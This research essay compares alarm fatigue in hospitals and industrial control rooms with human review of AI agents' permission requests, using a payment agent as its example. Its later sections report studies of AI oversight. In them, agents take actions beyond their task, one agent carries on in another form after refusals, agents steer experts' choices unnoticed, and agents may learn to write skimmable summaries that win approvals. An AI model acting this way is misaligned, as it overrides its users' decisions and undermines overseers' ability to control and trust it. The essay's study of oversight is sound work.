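Warnings in electronic health records are more like an agent's requests, because they appear on a screen and call for a decision. *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) reports how 112 primary care clinicians responded to drug warnings and reminders about care. Acceptance of reminders fell by 30% with each additional reminder during a patient's visit, and by 10% with each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

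Overall workload had no clear effect, and acceptance of a newly introduced reminder did not decline over time. The problem therefore seems to come more from crowded visits and repeated messages than from a gradual loss of attention. Patients who trigger many reminders may also have more pressing problems, which would give clinicians a good reason to postpone some of the reminders. If the accounts agent asks about the same supplier every month after the clerk has confirmed the account, the clerk will probably read the fifth request less carefully than the first.

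Overriding a warning can be the right decision. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, found that clinicians overrode about half of their drug warnings, and reviewers judged about half of the overrides they examined to be appropriate. For example, a doctor may already know that a patient has taken two drugs together for years without harm. The override rate therefore reflects a mixture of fatigue, good judgement and poor warnings, and so does the clerk's approval rate. If only 3% of the flagged requests had a real problem, a clerk who made no mistakes would still approve 97% of them.

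### A sepsis model tested outside its maker's data

A warning model can also perform much worse in a new hospital than its developer reported. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a sepsis prediction model made by Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment matters. It occurred in 7% of the 38,455 hospital stays in the test.

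Wong and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.63, below the 0.76–0.83 that Epic had reported. At the threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays but caught only 33% of those with sepsis, and its precision was 12%. Clinicians had already given many of the flagged patients with sepsis antibiotics promptly. A warning could most clearly have helped those who had not received them promptly, and the model flagged only 183 such patients, about 3% of all flagged stays.

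Wong and colleagues warned that so many alerts would cause fatigue, but their study measured the model's predictions, not how clinicians reacted to the alerts. In 2022, Epic revised the model, changing the definition of when sepsis begins, and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it. The 2021 figures therefore don't describe the newer version.

These results, like INSIGHT's with new objects, show why the accounts office should test a trigger on its own cases. The trigger may also flag mostly errors that the office's existing checks would have caught anyway, and measuring recall would not reveal this.

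### Reducing the number of alarms

Hospitals have cut alarms substantially with simple changes to thresholds. Meng’anyi and colleagues cite an American intensive care unit where alarms fell by 43% after it changed its default limits and trained its nurses. On another unit, raising the limit for a high heart rate from 120 to 130 beats per minute halved alarms.

Short delays also help, because many alarms end by themselves within seconds. Fernandes and colleagues cite a review in which waiting before notifying staff reduced false alarms by 25–67%. The accounts agent can use a delay to look up the supplier again before it asks the clerk. If its uncertainty score falls after the second search, the agent has become more certain but may still have the wrong supplier.

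A monitor can also combine readings from several sensors. If the heart trace suggests a fatal rhythm while the blood pressure sensor shows a regular pulse, the trace is almost certainly wrong. Bitan, O’Connor and colleagues (2012), in *Correlating data from different sensors to increase the positive predictive value*, programmed such combinations into the monitors of a ten-bed unit for heart surgery patients. A physician reviewed the alarms daily for 85 days. The table leaves out a fifth combination, which produced only one alarm.

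| Condition | Alarms | True alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast heart rate with low blood pressure | 221 | 170 | about 80% |
| Failure of the left side of the heart | 42 | 34 | 81% |
| Pressure on the heart from fluid or air | 24 | 1 | 4% |
| Low blood volume | 29 | 8 | 28% |

Only two of the four combinations had much higher precision than ordinary monitor alarms. The condition with the lowest precision was also very rare, with one true alarm in 564 patient days. Faulty pressure readings caused most of the false alarms for the last two conditions, so adding a sensor can add a source of error. All the true alarms for fast heart rates came from ten patients, so those results are less general than the number of alarms suggests.

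The accounts office could similarly combine the uncertainty score with a check that doesn't depend on the model, such as comparing the account number with the one on file. Combining two scores computed from the same token probabilities would help less, because they tend to be wrong in the same cases.

None of these reductions shows that patients fared better. A heart rate limit of 130 produces fewer alarms than one of 120, but the alarm also sounds later when a patient's heart rate is rising. Bitan and colleagues measured the precision of their alarms but did not test whether nurses responded faster or patients recovered more often. The ordinary alarms kept sounding with the same signals throughout the study, so the unit was no quieter.

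Reducing the number of alarms may not reduce nurses' fatigue with them. Lewandowska, Mędrzycka-Dąbrowska and colleagues (2023), in *Determining Factors of Alarm Fatigue among Nurses in Intensive Care Units*, cite a project that cut the number of alarms without reducing the nurses' reported fatigue. Giving nurses a manual on managing alarms has had a modest effect on how they respond. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, nurses responded effectively to 39% of alarms before they received the manual and 47% afterwards. An effective response meant checking the alarm and either dealing with its cause or informing a doctor.

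### What questionnaires measure

Much of the research on alarm fatigue relies on what nurses report instead of observing what they do. One common questionnaire has 13 items and gives a score from 8 to 44. *Degree of Alarm Fatigue and Mental Workload of Hospital Nurses* (Seok, Cho and colleagues, 2023) reports an average score of 28.6 on it among 90 nurses in Seoul. The item that contributed most was about often hearing noise on the ward. A nurse in a noisy unit could therefore get a fairly high score even while responding promptly to every alarm.

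The items also had low internal consistency, a measure of whether they capture the same thing, at 0.66 against the usual minimum of 0.7. The score did not correlate significantly with mental workload. Seok and colleagues write that recording or observing nurses' reactions when an alarm sounds would be better.

Lewandowska and colleagues gave 400 nurses in Poland a questionnaire on fatigue. Training, shift length and type of unit together explained no more than 6% of the differences in their scores. Working conditions may matter more than this suggests, because the questionnaire may measure fatigue badly or the survey may have left out important conditions, such as the number of false alarms on each unit.

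People may also describe their own behaviour too favourably. Of the 87 nurses in Nairobi whom Meng’anyi and colleagues surveyed, 78 said they never ignored alarms. Yet 45 of the same nurses said they at least sometimes disabled alarms that were sounding. The office would learn more by recording how often its clerk opens the invoice before approving a payment than by asking the clerk whether the requests still get full attention.

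### What carries over to agent review

The clerk's precision problem closely resembles the one in hospitals, but is worse in the example. About 11% of the rhythm alarms that Drew and colleagues checked were true, compared with 3% of the agent's requests. Workload, repeated messages and easy checks probably affect the clerk too, because their effects depend on how people divide their attention and not on anything specific to medicine. A request that shows both account numbers gives the clerk an easy check, much like the image in the control room experiment.

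Alarm fatigue would look different in the accounts office, though. A nurse who ignores a monitor leaves the patient without help, but if the clerk ignores a request, the agent stays paused and the payment doesn't go out. The dangerous response is to approve the request without reading it. That can happen very quickly, so although slow responses are a warning sign in hospitals, a reply from the clerk after two seconds may be more worrying than one after two hours.

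The clerk also has more control than a nurse over when to respond. Monitor alarms interrupt nurses, sometimes for an emergency that leaves only minutes to act. Most invoices can wait until the afternoon, so the clerk can review them together without interruption. Reviewers lose this advantage if the company uses agents for urgent work, such as stopping a cyberattack.

Office workers will probably get worse feedback than people in the experiments did. The students in the study by Dixon and colleagues saw after every trial whether they had been right. A clerk who approves a wrong payment may not find out until the real supplier complains weeks later, or may never find out. Each time the clerk carefully checks a correct payment, though, the result confirms that the request for review was unnecessary. One nurse manager told Liu and colleagues that harm from alarms seemed rare, so she sometimes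 gave the alarms little attention.

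## What control rooms learned about limiting alarms

Industrial control rooms had too many alarms, and the process industries responded by asking whether each one was needed. A refinery or chemical plant measures thousands of temperatures, pressures, flows and levels, and an alarm sounds when one of them passes a set limit. In older control rooms, every alarm needed its own lamp and wiring, so engineers had to choose which ones were worth the panel space. In a digital system, an engineer can add an alarm by typing in a limit. *Lessons in alarm management for well operations* (2024), a report from the oil and gas producers' association IOGP, describes how alarms tend to multiply when plants convert to digital systems. Safety reviews and plant upgrades add more. According to the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), it is often unclear at existing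 plants why a particular alarm exists. A token-level trigger is just as easy to add to every step of an AI agent's work.

An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. The IChemE Safety Centre gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example, and counts the flood as over when fewer than five arrive in ten minutes. One fault may cause a flood. If a pump stops, the flow behind it falls, a tank fills up and the machine that the pump feeds shuts down. Each change has an alarm, or several if more than one sensor measures it. A value that hovers around its limit can also set off the same alarm repeatedly, which engineers call chattering.

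### Milford Haven and Three Mile Island

On 24 July 1994, a thunderstorm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. In one unit, a vessel's outlet valve stayed shut while the control system showed it as open. The operators tried to keep the unit running, so liquid hydrocarbons kept flowing into the vessel but could not leave by the normal route. The liquid passed through the pressure relief system into the line to the flare, which burns off excess gas, and overfilled a drum meant to catch liquid before it reached the flare. A pipe at the drum's outlet broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded.

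The investigation report by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion. That is one every 2.4 seconds, or 25 times the threshold for an alarm flood. The alarms hid the warning that the flare drum was filling with liquid, and they did not indicate the closed valve. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary of the case, concludes that too many alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also criticises the control screens, which gave no overview of the process. A display that compared the flow into the vessel with the flow out could have shown the problem without any alarm.

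The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had followed a similar course. The President's Commission that investigated it found that over 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that listed the alarms fell more than an hour behind. Here too, the operators misread the position of a valve. An indicator light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it, but the valve was still open.

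Some operators avoid alarm floods by turning the alarms off. Before a gas well in Oklahoma blew out in 2018, both the day and the night driller had switched off the entire alarm system. IOGP reports that the system would have produced many non-critical alarms in the 14 hours before the blowout. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded that even if the system had been on, it would not have effectively warned the driller of the blowout.

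### Why every alarm must call for an action

Three publications set out how to prevent this. EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users, first appeared in 1999, and its fourth edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). The American standard, ISA-18.2, dates from 2009, and its current edition is ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016). The international standard, IEC 62682, adapts the American one, and its second edition is IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022).

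Control rooms share a narrow definition of an alarm. ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022), a technical report that accompanies ISA's alarm management standard, defines it as a signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". If the operator has nothing to do, the event may belong in a log but should not set off an alarm.

Engineers and operators apply this definition in a review called rationalisation. For each alarm, they record what happens if nobody responds, what the operator should do, and how long the operator has. Suppose a tank fills by one percentage point a minute, and an operator needs ten minutes to find the cause and close the inlet. An alarm at 95% would leave only five minutes before the tank overflows, while one at 80% would leave 20. If the team can't name an action, or the operator could never complete it in time,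 the team removes or redesigns the alarm.

The consequence and the available time also determine the alarm's priority. High priorities lose their meaning if too many alarms have them, so the publications suggest that about 80% of the alarms that sound should be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. According to the IChemE Safety Centre, a larger share of high-priority alarms means either that the plant is grossly unsafe or that someone assigned the priorities wrongly.

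### Limits on the alarm rate

After the review, the plant measures how many alarms each operator receives. The IChemE Safety Centre compiled these benchmarks from the 2016 American standard, its international counterpart and the third edition of the EEMUA guide:

| Measure, per operator console | Target | Suboptimal | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes | about 1 | about 2 | more than 2 |
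| Most alarms in any ten minutes | up to 10 | up to 20 | more than 20 |
| Share of time in a flood | under 1% | up to 2.5% | more than 2.5% |

The average is based on an operator taking about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the process recover. IEC describes the technical changes in its 2022 edition as minor. EEMUA's fourth edition is a more thorough revision, so its figures may differ from those in the table.

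Many plants exceed the targets. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* cites a study of 37 consoles that averaged 2.3 alarms per ten minutes in normal operation. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) notes that meeting EEMUA's recommendations may require cutting the number of alarms to about a tenth.

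According to Chemical Engineering, the limits rest largely on the practical experience of the companies whose staff sat on the committees. They did not come from experiments, and an industry consortium later commissioned two studies at Louisiana State University to test them.

In *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards*, Uhack (2010) had 39 volunteers, mostly engineering and construction students, run a simulated pipeline at 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 alarms per ten minutes. They responded about as quickly at each of the first four rates but significantly more slowly at 20. Grouping the alarms by priority instead of listing them by time reduced the delay. However, each scenario lasted only ten minutes, and a third of the alarms were high priority, far more than the standards recommend.

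*Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (Buddaraju, 2011) tested 25 professional pipeline and refinery operators for an hour at a time, with the recommended mix of alarm priorities. They averaged 19 seconds per alarm at 15 alarms per ten minutes and almost 26 seconds at 30. At the highest rate, alarms began to queue. This is expected if those seconds were all working time, since 30 alarms at 26 seconds each take 13 minutes. The operators kept up with high- and medium-priority alarms by spending less time on the others.

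These results suggest that the limits are cautious, at least for people who have nothing else to do. Real operators also adjust the process, talk to colleagues and keep records. The experiments varied how many alarms arrived and how the screen displayed them, but not how many were false, so they provide little evidence about the loss of trust that laboratory studies have found when most alarms are false.

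### From 250 alarms to five

Operators do not necessarily respond better when they get fewer alarms. Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* (2021) describes one of the few direct tests. Eleven operators from a Canadian ethylene plant worked through four emergencies on a realistic simulator. In each, a compressor failed and the operators had to isolate the plant. As they did, a valve stuck open while their screen showed it as closed, and they had to find it.

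An emergency produced about 250 alarms with the original system and about five with alarms that adapted to the state of the plant. An adaptive system suppresses alarms that only report the expected results of a shutdown, such as low flow through a pump the operator has just switched off. The researchers also tested software that carried out most of the shutdown itself, which reduced the operators' control actions from about 120 to eight.

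Operators reported a substantially lower workload with five alarms than with 250, but the plant burned off about the same amount of gas. That total covered the time from the first alarm until the operator found the faulty valve, so it gives little sign that fewer alarms helped anyone find it sooner. The shutdown software, which gave operators less to do, reduced both workload and burned gas, and it accounted for most of the measurable improvement in the plant. However, the test had only eleven operators, who all knew that some valve would fail, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the alarm change.

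A plant can make a smaller reduction without redesigning its whole system, because a few faulty or badly set alarms often cause much of the load. In a dissertation on a working plant, Snelgar investigated the worst alarms from a six-month period and found improvements that were projected to cut the alarm rate by 40%. The IChemE Safety Centre recommends making such projections by working out which alarms from the past month or year would still have sounded after the proposed changes. The accounts office could do the same with its agent's past requests before changing the trigger.

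### Reviewing the payment agent's requests

The accounts office can put each type of request through the same review:

| Request | What the clerk should do | If nobody responds correctly | Result of the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The model is uncertain about this payment" | Unclear | Unknown | Reject or redesign |
| "Two suppliers match this invoice" | Choose the supplier | The wrong company may get the money | Keep |
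| "The account number differs from the one on file" | Call the supplier on a known number | A fraudster may get the money | Keep, high priority |
| "The mailbox holds two copies of this invoice" | Nothing, if the agent can compare them | Usually nothing | Log only |

The first request does call for an action, checking the payment, but the clerk would have to check everything from the invoice date to the account number, whereas the second request requires a single decision. The office also could not say in advance how serious the problem behind the first request is or how long the check should take.

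A token score alone cannot produce the second request. It can show that the model was uncertain about the supplier's name, but other software has to search the register and find the two matches. If the office has that software, it can run the search on every invoice and may not need the score to find this problem. The score would be most valuable for problems that nobody thought to check for, which are also the cases where the request can't specify an action. To find out whether the score catches such problems, the office could log high scores for a month without sending them to the clerk, then have someone examine those payments for errors that the named checks missed.

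Priorities should depend on how soon a payment is due as well as on the expected loss. If the clerk reviews 200 requests a week, the recommended split would make about ten of them high priority.

The plants' rate limits apply less well to reviewing agents. In the earlier example, the trigger sent 496 requests a week, or 12.4 an hour over five eight-hour days. That is only just above the 12 an hour that the three publications treat as the most an operator can manage, but it is more than twice as many as the clerk has time to review carefully.

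The office should also watch for floods of review requests. If a large supplier changes its bank, the agent might stop at 60 invoices in one morning, all for the same reason. One request that covers all 60 would let the clerk call the supplier once.

### Known causes and trained operators

Engineers understand the physical causes of plant alarms. They know how fast a tank fills and what happens when it overflows, so they can set the limit and write the response years before the alarm sounds. A high token score, by contrast, can have many causes, from a serious mix-up to a harmless choice of words. The office can review types of request in advance, but it can't assign a single cause or deadline to a score.

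Plant operators also train for the alarms they will face. The ethylene operators took the test during required simulator sessions. Experience also makes a difference under pressure. In the Louisiana studies, the professionals did about as well as the students at ten alarms per ten minutes, but were about twice as fast at 20. An accounts clerk who reviews an agent's work may know the suppliers well but may never have practised spotting the agent's mistakes.

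IOGP's lesson from Three Mile Island is that a plant's safety should not depend on someone responding to an alarm, even when operators are trained and the causes are understood. In the accounts office, the payment system could likewise refuse any account number that is not in the supplier register, no matter how certain the agent is or what the clerk has approved.

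## How people review the requests of AI agents

In a study with 1,053 paid testers, people approved 86% of the clearly dangerous commands that a coding agent appeared to request. Anthropic published the result in August 2026. A research vendor had hired professional testers for a coding study, and they worked with Claude Code in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also ran its automated command classifier on the same commands. The published totals give this breakdown:

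| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and the classifier blocked 89.0%. If either could have stopped a command alone, together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only about 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier by itself.

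The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline looks like fatigue, but people who click through prompts quickly also reach the fiftieth one sooner, so the later group may have been less careful from the start. The low starting rate matters more than the decline, because at a steady 17% the testers would have blocked about 179 commands instead of 143 and still approved the other 874. Turan's simulation of a tiring reviewer assumed that the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, which was far too optimistic for people like these.

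A clerk who checks payments may well do better than the testers, who were not working on their own code and would not have been affected by a deleted file. Claude Code's prompts also did not depend on the agent's uncertainty, so the testers had no reason to think one prompt was more doubtful than another. Anthropic published the figures to defend replacing permission prompts with the classifier as the default, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. But a clerk could also do worse, because the commands were clearly dangerous, while a payment to the wrong one of two similar suppliers looks like any other payment.

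The study also provides little evidence about careful review. When Anthropic first described the classifier, it reported that it missed 17% of 52 real actions where the agent went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic conceded that switching to the classifier was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully checked every action by hand.

### Approvals in everyday use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. This figure is more informative, because users evidently do object to some requests. A plan sets out several actions at once, and users can compare it with what they want. However, they may reject a plan to try a different approach, so the 39% does not measure how often they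 catch errors.

Many users also reduce the number of prompts they get. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some shell commands without asking. Nearly all of these users had rules broad enough to allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts switched off.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a severely harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the flagged sessions that used the classifier. Because users chose their own settings, the two groups may have differed in other ways.

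*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent's actions ran with automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases, including some of those 80, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. A request to approve a payment of €4,800 has the same weakness if the account number appears only in the invoice.

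Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. An approval may therefore reflect habit or hurry rather than trust. One practitioner refused several requests, but the agent carried on with a different approach, and it was unclear whether it still respected the limit set by those refusals. If a clerk rejects an agent's payment request, for example, the office should make sure that the agent can't submit it again in another form.

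### When the agent favours an answer

An agent can also influence a reviewer by recommending an answer. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) tests this in a randomised trial. Fifty professionals in causal inference used Claude Code to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end an advisory programme. Their analysis involved four choices, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or relative to operating costs (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026).

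Each time, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The participants did not know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had instructions to stay honest and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Those who had already taken a side before the agent gave its view were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

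The agent's preference had a smaller effect on the final recommendation, 17 points, which was not statistically significant. But its preferences on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The agent may have influenced the conclusion mainly through the earlier choices. The agent in the accounts office could similarly influence the clerk by choosing which invoice and supplier record to show.

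Participants were mostly unaware of this influence or did not mention it. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Asking the clerk whether the agent affected a decision would therefore be a poor way to find out.

Neither option was wrong here, so following the agent was not necessarily a mistake. The agent was also useful. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 6% of the analyses done with it had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done without it.

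A request triggered by uncertainty is a worse occasion for following the agent, because the trigger is supposed to pick out the cases where the agent is least reliable. Suppose the agent cannot decide between two suppliers and its preferred one is right 60% of the time, while the clerk alone would be right 95% of the time. One way to get the trial's 86% is for people to adopt the agent's choice in 72% of cases and decide independently in the other 28%, agreeing by chance in half of those. If the clerk did the same, the answer would be right in

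0.72 × 0.60 + 0.28 × 0.95 = 0.70,

or 70% of cases. The recommendation would have turned a very reliable clerk into a mediocre one. This is probably too pessimistic, because the clerk can look up the right supplier, whereas the analysts' choices had no right answer. But the office can avoid the risk by having the agent show both suppliers without saying which one it prefers.

People do overrule agents when they have evidence to check. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant that drafted verdicts for analysts in a security operations centre, a team that investigates possible attacks on a company's computers. The analysts rejected its verdict outright on seven tickets. In one, the assistant had named a piece of malware as if it were on a computer, although it appeared in the alert only as background. In all seven, the assistant had reported an attack and the analyst decided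 there was none, so these cases don't show that the analysts would have noticed an attack that the assistant had called harmless.

### How oversight may wear down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing agents gradually makes people worse at it ("oversight degrades the overseer"). Reviewers lose practice and awareness, as Bainbridge described, so they find requests harder to judge and rely more on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation. An accounts clerk who has not matched an invoice to a supplier for a year may no longer notice that a company's address has changed.

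They also describe a feedback loop. Developers may use approvals as a sign that the agent did well and train it to get more of them. If tired reviewers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, the agent learns to write such summaries, even if nobody intends this, and reviewers then scrutinize them even less. A similar loop could affect the uncertainty trigger. If the office trains the trigger on past requests and labels every approved payment as correct, the errors that the clerk missed become examples of payments that need no review.

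Mitchell and colleagues compiled remedies from research on automation and added some of their own. Several would be easy to apply to payments:

| Remedy | In the accounts office |
|---|---|
| Commitment in advance | The clerk chooses a supplier before seeing the agent's choice |
| Action gating | The agent cannot pay until the clerk has verified the account number |
| Bounded autonomy | The agent pays small invoices from known suppliers without asking |
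| Batch review | The clerk reviews related payments together |
| Planted errors | Some requests contain a deliberate mistake, and the office records whether the clerk finds it |
| Breaks and rotation | Clerks alternate between reviewing requests and processing invoices themselves |
| Role separation | The reviewer gains nothing from a payment going out quickly |

Breaks, rotation, role separation and planted errors do not depend on the clerk noticing that their attention is slipping. The office can also track review times. If they get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, the clerk may have stopped reading. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance, that an employer could use the data to judge performance, and that people may start aiming for good review times instead of reviewing well. There is also early evidence that users dislike systems designed to make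 them rely less on AI.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. One reply is that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a plan. Usage figures for Claude Code suggest another problem, which is that some people adapt by no longer reviewing requests. The share of users with rules that skip permission prompts was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

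Mitchell and colleagues accept that clearer explanations and better logs are necessary but doubt that they would solve the problem. An explanation can be wrong and can increase unjustified trust, and no interface can fix a shift that is too long. Their argument that oversight erodes the reviewer's skill rests mostly on research into other kinds of automation, early studies of language model users and people's own reports. They did not test whether the remedies help people catch an agent's errors.

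### What the trigger and the reviewer catch together

The system stops an error only if the trigger flags it and the reviewer then notices it. If the trigger has a recall of 80% and the reviewer catches 13.6% of the errors in flagged cases, the share of all errors stopped is

0.80 × 0.136 = 0.109,

or about 11%. Of the 20 wrong payments in a week of 1,000, the trigger would flag 16 and the clerk would stop about two. The table gives the result for other combinations, including the testers' early and late rates and the 50% assumed for the clerk in earlier examples.

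| Share of flagged errors the reviewer catches | Trigger recall 50% | Trigger recall 80% | Trigger recall 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 4% | 5% |
| 13.6% | 6.8% | 10.9% | 13.6% |
| 17% | 8.5% | 13.6% | 17% |
| 50% | 25% | 40% | 50% |

If a reviewer catches errors as often as the average tester, even a trigger that flags every error would stop only 13.6% of them. Raising the reviewer's catch rate to 50% would stop far more errors than any improvement in the uncertainty score.

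The multiplication assumes that the reviewer's rate applies to the errors the trigger selects. The rate might be higher if the agent's doubt concerns something the clerk can see, such as two similar names, or lower if the payment also confuses the clerk. An office therefore has to measure the rate on its own requests. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to qualify agents for use in companies, treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or state as an assumption. It cites an analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

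Planting errors in an agent's requests is a practical way to measure how often a reviewer catches them, but a precise estimate takes a fair number of errors. If a reviewer catches 10 of 20, the 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points. If they catch 50 of 100, it is about 10 points.

### Whether rarer requests get better reviews

The testers saw mostly routine prompts, so their 13.6% may not apply to a trigger that fires only when the agent is unsure. A reviewer who gets fewer requests, with more real problems among them, might read each one properly. The drop from 17% to 5% over a session gives this some support, as does evidence from hospitals that clinicians accept fewer reminders when more arrive during a visit.

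Asking less often also means that the trigger misses more errors. In the earlier calculation for a score with an AUROC of 0.73 and a failure rate of 2%, a recall of 80% produced 496 requests a week, a recall of 50% produced 199, and a recall of 20% produced 47. If the clerk catches half of the flagged errors at 199 requests, they stop 25% of all errors. At 496 requests, they would stop more than that if they caught at least 32% of the flagged errors. At 47 requests, they could stop at most 20%, even if they caught every flagged error. Reducing the number of requests therefore stops more errors only if the share of flagged errors the clerk catches rises by a larger factor than recall falls.

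Some evidence suggests that better-targeted requests for review help. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft agent that sorts emails reported as possible phishing. Analysts who used it found up to 6.5 times as many real threats per minute as a control group, and the accuracy of their verdicts improved by 77%. Part of the benefit came from how the agent ordered the queue, but the agent also explained its verdicts, so the results do not show how much ordering alone would help. Microsoft was also testing its own product.

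*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closer to testing the objection. 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a pass for an airport lounge. One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a language model had decided in advance which actions to allow and which to send to the person. It sent ten, including all seven that went beyond the task. A third group wrote its own rules for when the agent should act, ask or stop.

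| Who decided when to ask | Requests per person | Share of unauthorised actions blocked | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, the agent always asked | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 s |
| A language model | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 s |
| The participant's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 s |

When the model chose which requests people reviewed, the share that concerned an unauthorised action rose from 39% to 70%. People also spent about 12 seconds on each request instead of 8, though this may only be because unauthorised actions take longer to judge. But the share of unauthorised actions they blocked fell slightly, from 59.6% to 53.9%, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

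People who wrote their own rules did worst. They set 81% of their rules to "ask", then approved two thirds of the unauthorised actions that the agent asked about. Their time in the table includes writing the rules. Some participants joined this group without random assignment, so its results are less certain.

The experiment only partly tests the objection. Eighteen requests in about ten minutes are too few to tire anyone, so cutting them to ten could not reduce fatigue much. Some participants may also have liked the additional actions. More than 80% of the people asked let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which was unnecessary but unlikely to do harm. Whether to approve a wrong account number depends much less on personal preference.

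Attention may also not help because people look at the wrong evidence. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same for every task, even though their success at finding defects varied widely. The clerk could likewise spend three minutes confirming the amount and due date of a forged invoice without checking the account number.

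In real work, how well people handle an agent's requests depends on what they have to do. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Jia, 2026) reports a randomised field experiment in customer service on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, where an algorithm passed some of an agent's chats to human workers. The workers preserved the quality of service when the agent could not solve a customer's problem. They were less effective, sent fewer messages and took less initiative when they received a chat because the customer was frustrated. They made more effort when they stepped in early. These findings are encouraging for an accounts agent that cannot choose between two suppliers, since the clerk gets a problem to solve instead of a finished payment to approve.

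None of these experiments used token probabilities to decide when to ask. Yan came closest, with a separate component that classifies tools and refers one to the user when the model's confidence is below 0.6, which happened for only 3 of 120 tools. No participant saw these requests. In a simulation of rules that forbid a kind of action, the referrals reduced the share of forbidden tools that could run without review from 14% to 11%, but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%.

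No published experiment seems to have measured how well people judge requests triggered by an agent's token-level uncertainty. In tests of the robot planner KnowNo, a person answered questions triggered by token probabilities, but the method treated every answer as correct. More broadly, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most research on overseeing AI as either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. Newer studies of approvals have often varied the interface. For example, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) gave 80 volunteers one of four prompt designs and collected 960 decisions, but it varied only the information in the prompt, not the reason for asking.

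The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Two groups of reviewers would receive the same planted errors, mixed with correct payments chosen by an uncertainty trigger for one group and at random for the other. These two groups would review the same number of requests, and a third group would review far more. Telling a 50% catch rate from a 30% one would take roughly 90 planted errors per group, and more if only a few reviewers handled them all, because the same person tends to make similar mistakes.

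## Ways to use uncertainty with fewer human reviews

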